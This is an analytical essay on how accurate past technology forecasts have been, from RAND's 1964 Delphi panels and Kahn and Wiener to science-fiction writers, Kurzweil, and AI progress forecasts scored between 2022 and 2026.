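| Wide use of drugs to change personality | 1983 (1980–2000) | Valium by 1970 or Prozac from 1988 | Unclear |
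| Controlled fusion power | 1986 (1980–2000) | Not yet | At least 40 years too early |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 (1984–2000) | Mid-2020s | About 35 years too early |
| Mining and making rocket propellant on the Moon | 1990 (1980–2020) | Not yet | At least 36 years too early |
| Control of regional weather | 1990 (1987–2000) | Not yet | At least 36 years too early |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 (1983–2000) | Not yet | At least 32 years too early |
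| Correcting some hereditary defects by altering genes | 2000 (1990–2010) | First lasting success of gene therapy, 2000 | About 0 |
| Commercial rocket transport between continents | 2000 (1985–never) | Not yet | At least 26 years too early |

Excluding the one about personality drugs, four of the forecasts were right to within about a year, and the other seven were at least 26 years too early. Three of the four accurate forecasts were for developments the panels expected within six years, and engineers were already building the rockets and satellites while companies were already selling the pill. The only accurate long-range forecast was the genetic one, and it counts as accurate only under some definitions, because the first approved treatment that edits a patient's own genes came in 2023.

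The sample isn't random. Half of its items come from a table of developments with possible military uses, which may be why it includes so much weather control and rocketry. But the space panel's other long-range forecasts did no better. Gordon and Helmer's summary has a permanent Moon base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, and a crewed landing on Mars by 2000. The space panel agreed closely on dates up to about 1980, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the firm timetable its members worked to. American politicians abandoned that timetable soon after the first Moon landings.

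Three of the panels also gave a year by which they were 90% sure each event would happen, typically 1.8 times as far away as their 50% year. A panel whose 50% year for fusion was 22 years off was therefore about 90% sure of having it by 2004. The same ratio gives 1991 at the latest for translation, 2011 for the IQ machine, the lunar propellant and the weather control, and 2018 for general immunisation. All six missed these dates, and would still have missed them with a ratio of 2.0, the top of the usual range. Well-calibrated forecasts should miss their 90% dates about one time in ten, but at least six of the twelve here did.

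### The machine with an IQ above 150

The automation panel's item on machine intelligence was originally much more ambitious. In the second round, Gordon and Helmer asked when computing machines would become "the most significant intelligence on earth". Opinions differed so widely that the upper quartile was "never".

In the third round, they asked instead about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median forecast was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. For the last round, they explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. They also relayed a minority's argument that twenty years would be enough because researchers would have solved general pattern recognition by then. The median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000.

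Gordon and Helmer present this as a success for careful wording, and the answers did become more consistent. But the change in the panel's date isn't drift, because the first question was about machines surpassing humanity and the last was about passing a test.

The final range also missed the actual date. Models that can read both text and diagrams reached this level in the mid-2020s, at about the upper quartile of the third round. One more round of feedback narrowed the range from 40 years to 16 and lowered its upper end to 2000.

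The automation panel expected the IQ machine before car autopilots, and car autopilots before newspapers delivered to the home by wire. They arrived in the reverse order. People began reading newspapers online in the mid-1990s, driverless cars began carrying paying passengers around 2020, and the IQ machine came last. The panel was about right in expecting shops and banks to be linked for credit checks in the later 1970s. Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts were likewise more accurate about storing information than about handling meaning.

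The accuracy of the panels' machine translation forecasts depends on the wording. The science panel's item said only "automated language translators", and its median date was between 1971 and 1975. The US Air Force began using a crude program to translate Russian in 1970, so that forecast was accurate if crude translation counts. The automation panel's item specified correct grammar, which programs didn't reliably produce until they switched to neural networks around 2016.

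### Two friendly reviews

*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), a short RAND article looking back at the study, lists artificial organs, oral contraception, machine translation and robots that displace workers among the forecasts that came true. It checks only whether things had happened by 2020, so machine translation counts as a success even though it came about forty years later than the panels expected. A forecaster whose dates are always too early would do very well in such a review if it were done late enough.

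The clearest failure in Bauman is the population forecast. The panel expected about 8 billion people in 2100, but the world already had 7.8 billion in 2020, so the forecast was wrong by about eighty years. The panel also forecast 5.1 billion for 2000, when the actual figure was 6.1 billion. Extrapolating from the 1963 figure at 2% a year, roughly the growth rate at the time, would have given about 6.4 billion. The panel deliberately forecast below this trend because it expected birth rates to fall, which they did, but later than expected.

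Bauman also wrongly says that one panellist predicted lifting enemy troops off the ground by controlling gravity, which makes the panellists sound odder than they were. The science panel did give a date for controlling gravity, later this century, but the idea about enemy troops comes from a column in which Gordon and Helmer added their own guesses about military uses.

Gordon's later guide names thirteen successes and five big misses (fusion, general immunisation, weather control, the landing on Mars and the population forecast). That would be a score of 72%, against the 45% that Albright's judges gave Kahn and Wiener, but Gordon was judging his own study and calls his review cursory. His eighteen examples come from charts with 136 items. He also reworded some forecasts in ways that made them easier to meet. "Reliable weather forecasts" in 1964 became "more reliable weather forecasts", which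 almost any progress would satisfy.

### Did the dates recede?

Gordon and a colleague, R. H. Ament, made a new set of technology forecasts, which appeared in a September 1969 report. The report is listed by the Institute for the Future, which Gordon and Helmer had helped to found. In 1970 Ament reviewed the 1964 forecasts in light of the new ones. Gordon mentions that review in his guide but doesn't say how many dates had moved or in which direction.

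The 1964 answers do tell us how far a consistent panel should have moved. If the chance per year of an invention were constant, the 90% year would be 3.3 times as far away as the 50% year. The panels' ratio of 1.8 means that they expected the yearly chance to rise. A curve that fits this ratio is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/x)²)

where S(t) is again the probability of no arrival after t years, and x is the number of years to the median. The typical item on the automation panel was 20 years away. After five years without it, by the halving rule from the section on measuring drift, the new median M, counted from 1964, satisfies

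(M/20)² = (5/20)² + 1

This gives M = 20.6. A panel that learned nothing else between 1964 and 1969 should have moved such a date about seven months later, a drift slope of 0.12. If the dates slipped by several years, the experts had probably received bad news or realized they had been too optimistic. A slope near 1, as in the joke, would have been inconsistent with their own 90% dates.

A simple count of dates that moved would be hard to interpret, though. According to Gordon's guide, one Delphi panel's results don't predict another panel's answers. The forecast date for personality drugs moved by 67 years between two rounds of the same study, far more than five years of ordinary drift could produce. The items left to ask about in 1969 were also the slower ones, so selection would add some false drift.

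*Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) reports that researchers asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi study to review their own predictions. With hindsight, the forecasts looked too optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. They would presumably have given later dates the second time, which means a slope above 0. This is only one study, and after eight years it could check only the forecasts with early dates, which are the most likely to look hasty.

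### Agreement and accuracy

Some panellists doubted the method from the start. One objected that publishing a forecast might make it come true or prevent it, so no honest number was possible. Gordon and Helmer replied that a forecast can still be consistent with its own effect. For example, an event might have an 80% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and every ten percentage points in the published forecast might frighten people into lowering the real chance by five points. Publishing x then gives a real chance of 0.8 − 0.5x. The published and real chances are equal at x = 0.53, so a forecast of 53% is correct once everyone has read it. This answers the logical objection, but a panellist would need to know how people will react to calculate such a forecast.

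Harold Sackman, writing for RAND in 1974, made the more damaging criticism that Delphi treats agreement among experts as if it were accuracy. He argued that showing people the majority view and asking them to reconsider will produce agreement whether or not the majority is right. Helmer called this a "singularly vituperative attack" based on misconception, and in 1975 the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted a whole issue to responses.

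RAND had already collected some evidence on this. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, gave 151 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, a two-round Delphi with forty questions about events due within about six months. The students worked in eight groups of about twenty, and each group answered half of the questions. They also rated how much they knew about each one. Dalkey and Brown later found usable answers to 32 of the questions and measured each group's error as

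|ln(group median / true value)|

An error of 1 therefore means that the group was wrong by a factor of about 2.7, and this was roughly the average.

Groups whose answers were more spread out tended to be less accurate. In the first round, the correlation between spread and error was 0.63, compared with 0.39 for general-knowledge questions in earlier experiments. Groups that rated their own knowledge higher tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of −0.60 between self-rating and error. Together the two measures explain a little under half of the variation in error, so someone who has only the experts' answers can get a useful hint about which ones to trust.

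Feedback then made agreement a weaker guide to accuracy. In the second round the group answer improved in 35% of cases, got worse in 11% and stayed the same in the rest. The average error fell by only about 4%, while the spread shrank much more. On 29 of the 32 questions, the error grew relative to the spread, typically by a factor of 1.8. Dalkey and Brown call this "overconvergence". So Sackman was right about the agreement that Delphi produces, but first-round agreement does carry information about accuracy.

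Students' guesses about events a few months away can't show how well experts forecast over thirty years. In the 1964 study, feedback cut the typical quartile range to five-eighths of its original width. Gordon and Helmer also found that the final range was on average about as wide as the distance to the median. The median forecasts for regional weather control and for making propellant on the Moon were both 26 years away. The range was only 13 years for weather control, which means the science panel agreed unusually well, and 40 years for lunar propellant. Neither has happened, and nobody could have told from the narrow range that the panel was especially wrong about the weather.

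*The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from the 1970s, also defends such studies. It argues that we should judge forecasts by how well they separate genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty, not by how uncertain they are. This standard is reasonable, and the panel's forecast for the IQ machine fails it. In the third round, a quarter of the panel put the machine in 2025 or later. This reflected genuine uncertainty about a hard problem, and the fourth round removed most of that disagreement.

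## Which forecasters and methods did better

RAND's panellists included specialists in rockets and computing, yet most of their long-range dates were decades too early. Other people or methods might have done better, but finding out requires scoring different kinds of old forecasts under one rule, which only a few researchers have tried.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or seemed to be on their way to coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular field was unrelated to it. People who expected things to stay the same did about as well as people who expected change.

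Armstrong and Sotala once reported that expertise also made little difference to AI predictions, but they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. Wise's study is therefore better evidence that expertise matters little. However, it probably covers only people who chose to make their forecasts public, as do the collections of AI predictions.

### Methods, and the reports behind them

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), funded by Open Philanthropy, is the largest comparison of methods. Analysts at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology took 761 usable forecasts of ten years or more from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, and could establish the outcome of 435. A forecast succeeded if the event came within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. For example, a 1964 forecast of an event in 1984 succeeded if the event happened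 between 1978 and 1990.

| Method | Successes |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating measured trends | 38 of 80 (48%) |
| Judging trends without measurements | 15 of 37 (41%) |
| Models | 41 of 109 (38%) |
| Scenarios and gaming | 40 of 133 (30%) |
| Asking experts | 10 of 61 (16%) |

(The table leaves out two methods with only seven or eight forecasts each.)

Mullins concludes that both kinds of trend analysis are more accurate than expert opinion. If each forecast were an independent test, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between measured trends and experts about once in ten thousand times. But 60 of the 61 expert forecasts come from Gordon and Helmer's RAND study, whose panels shared organisers, questionnaires and much of their membership. The test therefore establishes only that RAND's 1964 study scored worse than three reports that extrapolated trends.

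Reports that used the same method also varied widely in accuracy. NASA's 1970s *Outlook for Space* extrapolated trends and got 19 out of 28 forecasts right. The UN's food agency did the same for agriculture in 1980 and got 2 out of 10. The analysts had to interpret most of the NASA forecasts to some extent before grading them, which may have raised the report's score.

The mix of subjects doesn't explain RAND's low score, because technology forecasts as a whole succeeded 37% of the time, close to the 41% for population forecasts and well above the 18% for economic ones. RAND's panels may have forecast technologies that were harder to develop. The science panel started from inventions that the world urgently needed, so its list included ambitious ones such as fusion power and weather control.

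RAND's panels don't seem to have beaten a random guess either. The analysts calculated that picking dates at random would succeed 21% of the time. Experts succeeded 17% of the time after the analysts removed three extreme misses, which was not significantly different from 21%. The Bryce report's summary claims that every method did better than random guessing, but its test could only show that a method did worse, and failing to show that isn't evidence that the method did better.

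An appendix to the report instead counts 9 expert successes out of 61 and gives a probability of 0.04 for a result that poor, which would make the experts significantly worse than chance. That probability looks like a mistake, because if the true rate were 21%, nine or fewer successes would come up about 15% of the time. RAND's panels seem to have chosen years about as well as random guessing would have.

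Counting the extreme misses, about 22 of the 61 expert forecasts (36%) had come true by 2018, on time or not, compared with 54 of the 80 forecasts from measured trends (68%). These data don't support the earlier finding that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen than when, which comes from *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013), a study on which Mullins also worked.

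Among the expert forecasts that came true, the event arrived about six years earlier than predicted on average. This makes the panels look cautious partly because the average leaves out events that still haven't happened, such as fusion power. Some of the early arrivals are also doubtful matches. The analysts matched a forecast of lightweight rocket weapons for soldiers by 1984 to the bazooka, which dates from 1942, but suspected they had misunderstood the forecast.

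### Longer forecasts

One of the more surprising results in the Bryce report is that the length of a forecast made no difference. Forecasts for ten years ahead succeeded about as often as forecasts for thirty. This comes partly from the scoring rule, which allows a longer forecast a bigger error. For a forecast of t years, the event can fall in any of about 1 + 0.6t years. The analysts assumed that a guesser's event could happen at any time in a span of 59 years, so the guesser's chance of success is

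(1 + 0.6t) / 59

| Length of forecast | Success rate | Random guess |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16 of 47 (34%) | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 42 of 128 (33%) | 17% (for 15 years) |
| More than 20 years | 94 of 260 (36%) | 32% (for 30 years) |

The ten-year forecasts did nearly three times as well as guessing, but the longest ones were hardly better than guessing. The last column is rough because the 59-year span is somewhat arbitrary, but the chance of guessing right would rise with the length of the forecast whatever span we chose.

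Fye's study used the same 30% rule and did find a drop. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, give its figures as 38–39% for forecasts of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. That 14% is less than half of what the Bryce analysts later found for long forecasts. Open Philanthropy chose the reports for the later study partly for their analytical rigour, so better sources may explain some of the difference.

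### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

People who criticise or defend futurists tend to pick examples that suit them. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, tried to avoid this by picking people famous for something other than forecasting. He chose the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and asked Arb Research to score the predictions in their nonfiction.

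Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and marked each prediction right, wrong, or ambiguous (including near misses). Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average horizon of that writer's dated predictions. Karnofsky's totals cover predictions with horizons of thirty years or more, and his percentages exclude the ambiguous ones. The last column below counts those as wrong.

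| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right | Share right if ambiguous counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use the screen of a phone to study documents and read passages from books, and that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. To separate bold predictions from safe ones, Arb rated the difficulty of predictions by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein from 1 (already common knowledge) to 5 (no trend to go on). On predictions rated 4 or 5, Asimov got 48% right and Clarke 58%, but Heinlein got only 1 out of 17. The raters already knew what had happened, though, and a prediction can look more obvious once it has come true.

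Arb also separated predictions about what a technology would be able to do from predictions about its interaction with the economy or culture. Subtracting the first group from the totals gives the second:

| | What the technology could do | Economy and culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

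All three did better on the technology than on its effects. Wise had found that predictions from before 1940 were also significantly less accurate about a technology's effects than about the technology itself. *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal survey of old predictions, similarly suggests that futurists were fairly good at judging what would be feasible, often too early with their dates, and bad at foreseeing long-term social consequences.

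Karnofsky calls Asimov's record impressive and Heinlein's bad, with Clarke somewhere in between. He argues that their predictions were casual remarks by professional entertainers, and that modern AI forecasts should do better because they involve thousands of hours of research, explicit probabilities and training in calibration. The RAND study is some evidence against this plausible argument, because its panellists gave probabilities and exchanged arguments over several rounds but finished at the bottom of the Bryce comparison.

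Choosing writers by their fame in fiction may not fully remove the selection problem, because a writer whose imagined future soon looked ridiculous was probably less likely to end up in the Big Three.

### How one futurist scored both 86% and 7%

Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions were right. The software engineer Dan Luu checked a Wikipedia list of predictions that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited in support of that figure. Of the 59 predictions he could grade, he found 4 correct, or 7%. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and nobody on it did well. He scored the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon at 10%.

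A forecaster's score can depend heavily on the rule for combining graders' opinions. Stuart Armstrong had volunteers grade 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019, on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). A reply to Luu, *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, reanalyses those grades after removing nine graders who had skipped a lot of questions. The number of predictions that count as true is 3 if the average grade must be below 1.5, 8 if the average must be below 2, 6 if the median must be 1, and 14 if 1 only has to be the most common grade. Kurzweil's score therefore ranges from 3% to 13%.

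Vague wording causes much of the disagreement between graders. One of the 105 predictions, about cochlear implants, was most often graded "true", but its average grade was about 2.5 because people had different ideas of what "very effective" and "widely used" meant. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years. Arb's grader took this to mean travel for the masses and marked it wrong. A reader objected that Heinlein wrote it eight years before Sputnik and was right if he meant any space travel.

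Partial credit raises scores, sometimes by a lot. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*, Paul Crabtree found that about 80% of the predictions in H. G. Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations* were at least partly right. Luu gives no credit for near misses. But marking the three science-fiction writers down for every ambiguous prediction, as in the last column of the table above, lowers their scores by only three to nine percentage points. Their scores are still four to six times Luu's figure for Kurzweil, so most of the gap must have some other cause.

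Part of the difference in accuracy comes from how difficult the predictions were. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled public bets when Luu looked at his record, mainly by betting against people who expected something drastic. Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu points out that Kurzweil's few successes were mostly safe predictions.

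The grader's choice of what counts as a prediction also matters. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer asked OpenAI's GPT-4o model to extract the predictions from one article by Asimov, and it found between 6 and 17 on different runs, even with settings meant to make its answers repeatable. A later model, o1, was more consistent. When Spicer then had a model grade the predictions by Arb's rules, it gave the same score as Arb on 7 out of 10 and was generally harsher on the rest.

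Luu refused to grade statements that something "may" happen, because they can't turn out false. This is fair to what the forecasters wrote, but it removes the cautious predictions and leaves the confident ones. A commenter on the reply to Luu was annoyed that Luu then blamed futurists for being too certain. When an author wrote that something was possible given enough research progress, Kott and Perconti instead reworded it as a plain statement that it would exist by 2020 and graded that.

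So a futurist whom Luu graded at 10% and a writer whom Arb graded at 40% might be equally good. Comparisons within one study are much safer, because the same grading standard usually applies to both sides.

### Information and physical technologies

The clearest such comparison is between subject areas. Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a magazine article, a book by a think-tank researcher and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts they felt qualified to judge, from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". A forecast counted as entirely true if somebody in any technologically advanced country had built and properly tested the system, put it on sale or started using it, even experimentally. Most graders gave 0.5 to the forecast that combat aircraft would use tilting rotors.

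The average score was 0.76, far above most of the figures so far. Forecasts about collecting, processing and attacking information averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and physical protection averaged 0.65. If we count forecasts with at least half marks as correct, 36 of the 38 information forecasts and 30 of the 43 physical ones were correct. Chance would produce a gap that wide less than once in 200 times. If half marks don't count, the numbers fall to 32 and 27, and chance would produce the resulting gap about once in 29 times.

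There are good reasons to distrust the 0.76. A forecast for 2020 counted as correct if the technology arrived at any earlier date, so forecasts were not penalized for being too cautious, as they were in the Bryce study. Kott and Perconti also dropped statements that were too vague to assess. They were the chief scientist and the director of the US Army Research Laboratory, and they use the result to argue that long-term forecasts can guide research spending. They also give a more generous figure of 89%, which counts a forecast as correct if it pointed to a kind of research that has made progress and still gets funding, a test that the Army's own spending could help a forecast pass.

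These problems affect the gap between the two groups much less, because the same people graded both. The gap also agrees with other studies. Albright's judges rated Kahn and Wiener's computing and communication forecasts well above the rest. Fye found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but could not explain the difference from the data.

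Within the information group, sensors scored 0.95 and electronic warfare 0.94. Command and control, which includes interpreting information and making decisions, scored 0.81. The difference and the groups are small, but the pattern matches the 1960s lists, where forecasters did better on technology for moving and storing information than on machines that had to understand it.

### Results by type of forecaster

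The best-supported result is that forecasts about information technology did better than others, since three studies found this while covering different periods and using different graders. The effects of technology were harder to predict than the technology itself, both in Wise's study and for all three science-fiction writers. Only Wise's study found that expertise barely helps.

The evidence that expert panels forecast poorly comes almost entirely from RAND. The one other panel with a long enough record did much better. It made 18 predictions for a 1981 study of mental health care, nine that something would happen and nine that something wouldn't. Kott and Perconti report that 13 had turned out right by 2011. Coin tosses would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty.

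The last column of the table shows which results come from the 1960s and which come from other periods and are only analogous.

| Forecasters | Result | Source of the score | 1960s forecasts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's expert panels, 1964 | 11 of 61 near the predicted year (18%) | Mullins | Yes |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | 12 of 32 near the predicted year (38%) | Mullins | Yes |
| Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations, 1967 | About 45% right by 2000 | Albright | Yes |
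| UN population staff, 1969 | 17 of 40 near the predicted year (43%) | Mullins | Yes |
| Three science-fiction writers | 32% to 47% right | Karnofsky | Partly |
| American experts and non-experts, 1890–1940 | Under half right, with little difference between them | Wise | No, analogous |
| Expert panel on mental health care, 1981 | 13 of 18 right (72%) | Kott and Perconti | No, analogous |
| Writers on military technology, 1990s | 0.76 on average, with partial credit | Kott and Perconti | No, analogous |
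| Ray Kurzweil | 4 of 59 right (7%) | Luu | No, analogous |

RAND's total is one higher than the figure for experts in the earlier table because one of its successes came from a scenario.

Only the three rows from the Bryce study compare different 1960s forecasters scored by the same analysts under the same rule. The expert panels came last, at less than half the rate of the other two. But the forecasters weren't answering the same questions. The UN staff were projecting the growth of towns and cities, which rarely changes quickly, and the 32 forecasts by Kahn and Wiener include some about population and the labour force. Unlike the expert panels, the UN staff and Kahn and Wiener weren't asked when to expect fusion power or a machine with an IQ above 150.

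## How short-range AI forecasts have scored since 2022

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI in 2040 yet. But since 2022 forecasters have also predicted AI test scores, company revenue and mathematical proofs, mostly one to four years ahead, and many of those predictions have come due. Unlike RAND's 1964 panels, which mostly expected things decades too early, the recent AI forecasts have mostly expected things too late, with some important exceptions.

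### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts 172 questions about threats to humanity, in a contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By 2025 it could score 38 of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on four AI results that then happened:

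| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these averages are treated as probabilities of AI doing at least as well as it did, a calibrated group should average about 50% over many questions, because its probabilities would spread evenly between 0 and 100%. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated group would average 9.7% or less, as the superforecasters did, about one time in a thousand, and 24.6% or less, as the experts did, about one time in 25. The questions weren't independent, because progress in the same kind of model contributed to all four results.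 If the results had been perfectly correlated, the chances would be about one in ten and one in four. So the superforecasters were probably too pessimistic about AI, while the evidence against the experts is weaker.

Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects like weapons and energy, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups were much more accurate than members of the educated public, but less accurate than two crude rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The tournament's median forecast beat most individuals but showed no sign of beating the trend rule.

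### Todd's eighteen months

Todd compared forecasts with events over the eighteen months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts were also too slow, but by less, and company leaders were a little too fast. Some of the numbers come from the LEAP panel, which Todd joined in August 2025:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
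| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming contest problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
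| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion in July 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel on the first two rows, so most of the panel did worse. On LiveCodeBench Pro, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected models to score 60% or more by 2030. Models were already within seven percentage points of that score in 2025.

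Todd blames two habits for the slow forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new one continued. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated what steady exponential progress does to a low test score. A score that rises from 2% to 4% in a year has doubled, and a forecaster who adds another two points each year expects 10% three years later, while one who keeps doubling expects 32%. (Doubling has to stop somewhere, since scores can't pass 100%.)

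Todd chose the measures, and the finding that almost everybody expected progress to be too slow is convenient for Todd. In March 2025 Todd had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and readers had accused the article of accepting company hype uncritically. Todd does report contrary results. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

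That last forecast also shows how scoring forecasts before their deadlines creates a bias. In October 2026, a forecast for December could already have proved too slow, because the event had happened, but it couldn't yet have proved too fast. Four of the five rows above rest on deadlines at the end of 2026, so any scoring done before then will find more forecasts that were too slow than too fast. The bias can't explain the results for LiveCodeBench Pro and FrontierMath, where scores passed the 2026 forecasts a full year early, but a fair count has to wait until January 2027.

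A different choice of forecasts gives the opposite result. By August 2026 the AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its headline predictions, and four of them had expected too much too soon. Those four include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one correct prediction was the Olympiad gold medal, which the superforecasters of 2022 had given a 2.3% chance. Forecasts that little will happen rarely make headlines, so this sample leans toward bold predictions.

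### Milestones that came early

AI researchers have also expected several milestones in their own field later than they arrived. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median forecast for AI writing simple Python code was around 2027, and models could do it by 2024 at the latest. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least an even chance that an AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, and the same for downloading and fine-tuning a language model by itself. Coding agents could do both by 2026.

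The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, according to Todd, more than a thousand researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI solved one of the seven, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, 21 months later, in September 2026.

Other forecasters did better, but still not well. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Spread evenly over fifteen years, that is about a 6% chance each year, and it happened within the first year. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of doing so by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it. He did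 so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

These examples all involve work done on a computer and date from 2022 or later. Most tasks from the 2016 survey, such as truck driving, got later dates in the newer surveys. We also can't simply count the early arrivals, because a milestone expected in 2028 could already have arrived early but can't yet be late.

### The survey of forecasts for 2025

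The fairest test of the last few years fixed its questions, deadline and respondents in advance. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the questions and the 421 respondents' answers, and Epoch AI reviewed the results a year later.

| | Level given to respondents | Median forecast | Result | Actual rise as a share of the forecast rise |
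|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
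| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | About 15% |

The median forecast was nearly exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench and too low on the other two tests. Part of the Cybench error came from the survey itself, because the organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had measured 45%. Adding the median forecast's 27-point rise to the correct figure gives 72%, which halves the error.

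The revenue forecast was still too low after the same correction. The $4.7 billion baseline was out of date, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have taken revenue from $6.4 billion to about $22 billion, but revenue grew by a factor of 4.8.

The FrontierMath result makes the forecasters look better at forecasting than they were. OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through the survey, with a score of about 24%. Binksmith and colleagues note that this already exceeded the median that earlier respondents had given for the end of 2025. The final median of 40% depended on people who answered after the announcement. These later respondents made up 275 of the 413 people on the leaderboard, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

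Respondents also gave a 60% probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for cybersecurity and 65% that it would do so for model autonomy, and both happened. They gave only 30% to a "high" rating for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, which Epoch AI also counts as having happened. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave that question unresolved because OpenAI had replaced its rating system, so counting the forecast as a miss depends on a judgement that could have gone the other way. Lifland, who helped to write the survey, also decided how to resolve its questions.

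These respondents weren't typical. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030, seventeen years before the median in the latest full researcher survey. This unusually hopeful group predicted the test scores fairly accurately, which fits with the more cautious groups underestimating progress. But within the survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were slightly less accurate than people who expected it later, by a margin that chance could explain.

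### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario rather than a set of separate forecasts, so Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, grade it by comparing the pace of real progress with the scenario's. If a quantity doubles in six months in the scenario but takes eight in reality, progress is at 75% of the scenario's pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they put the overall pace at about 65% for the first year.

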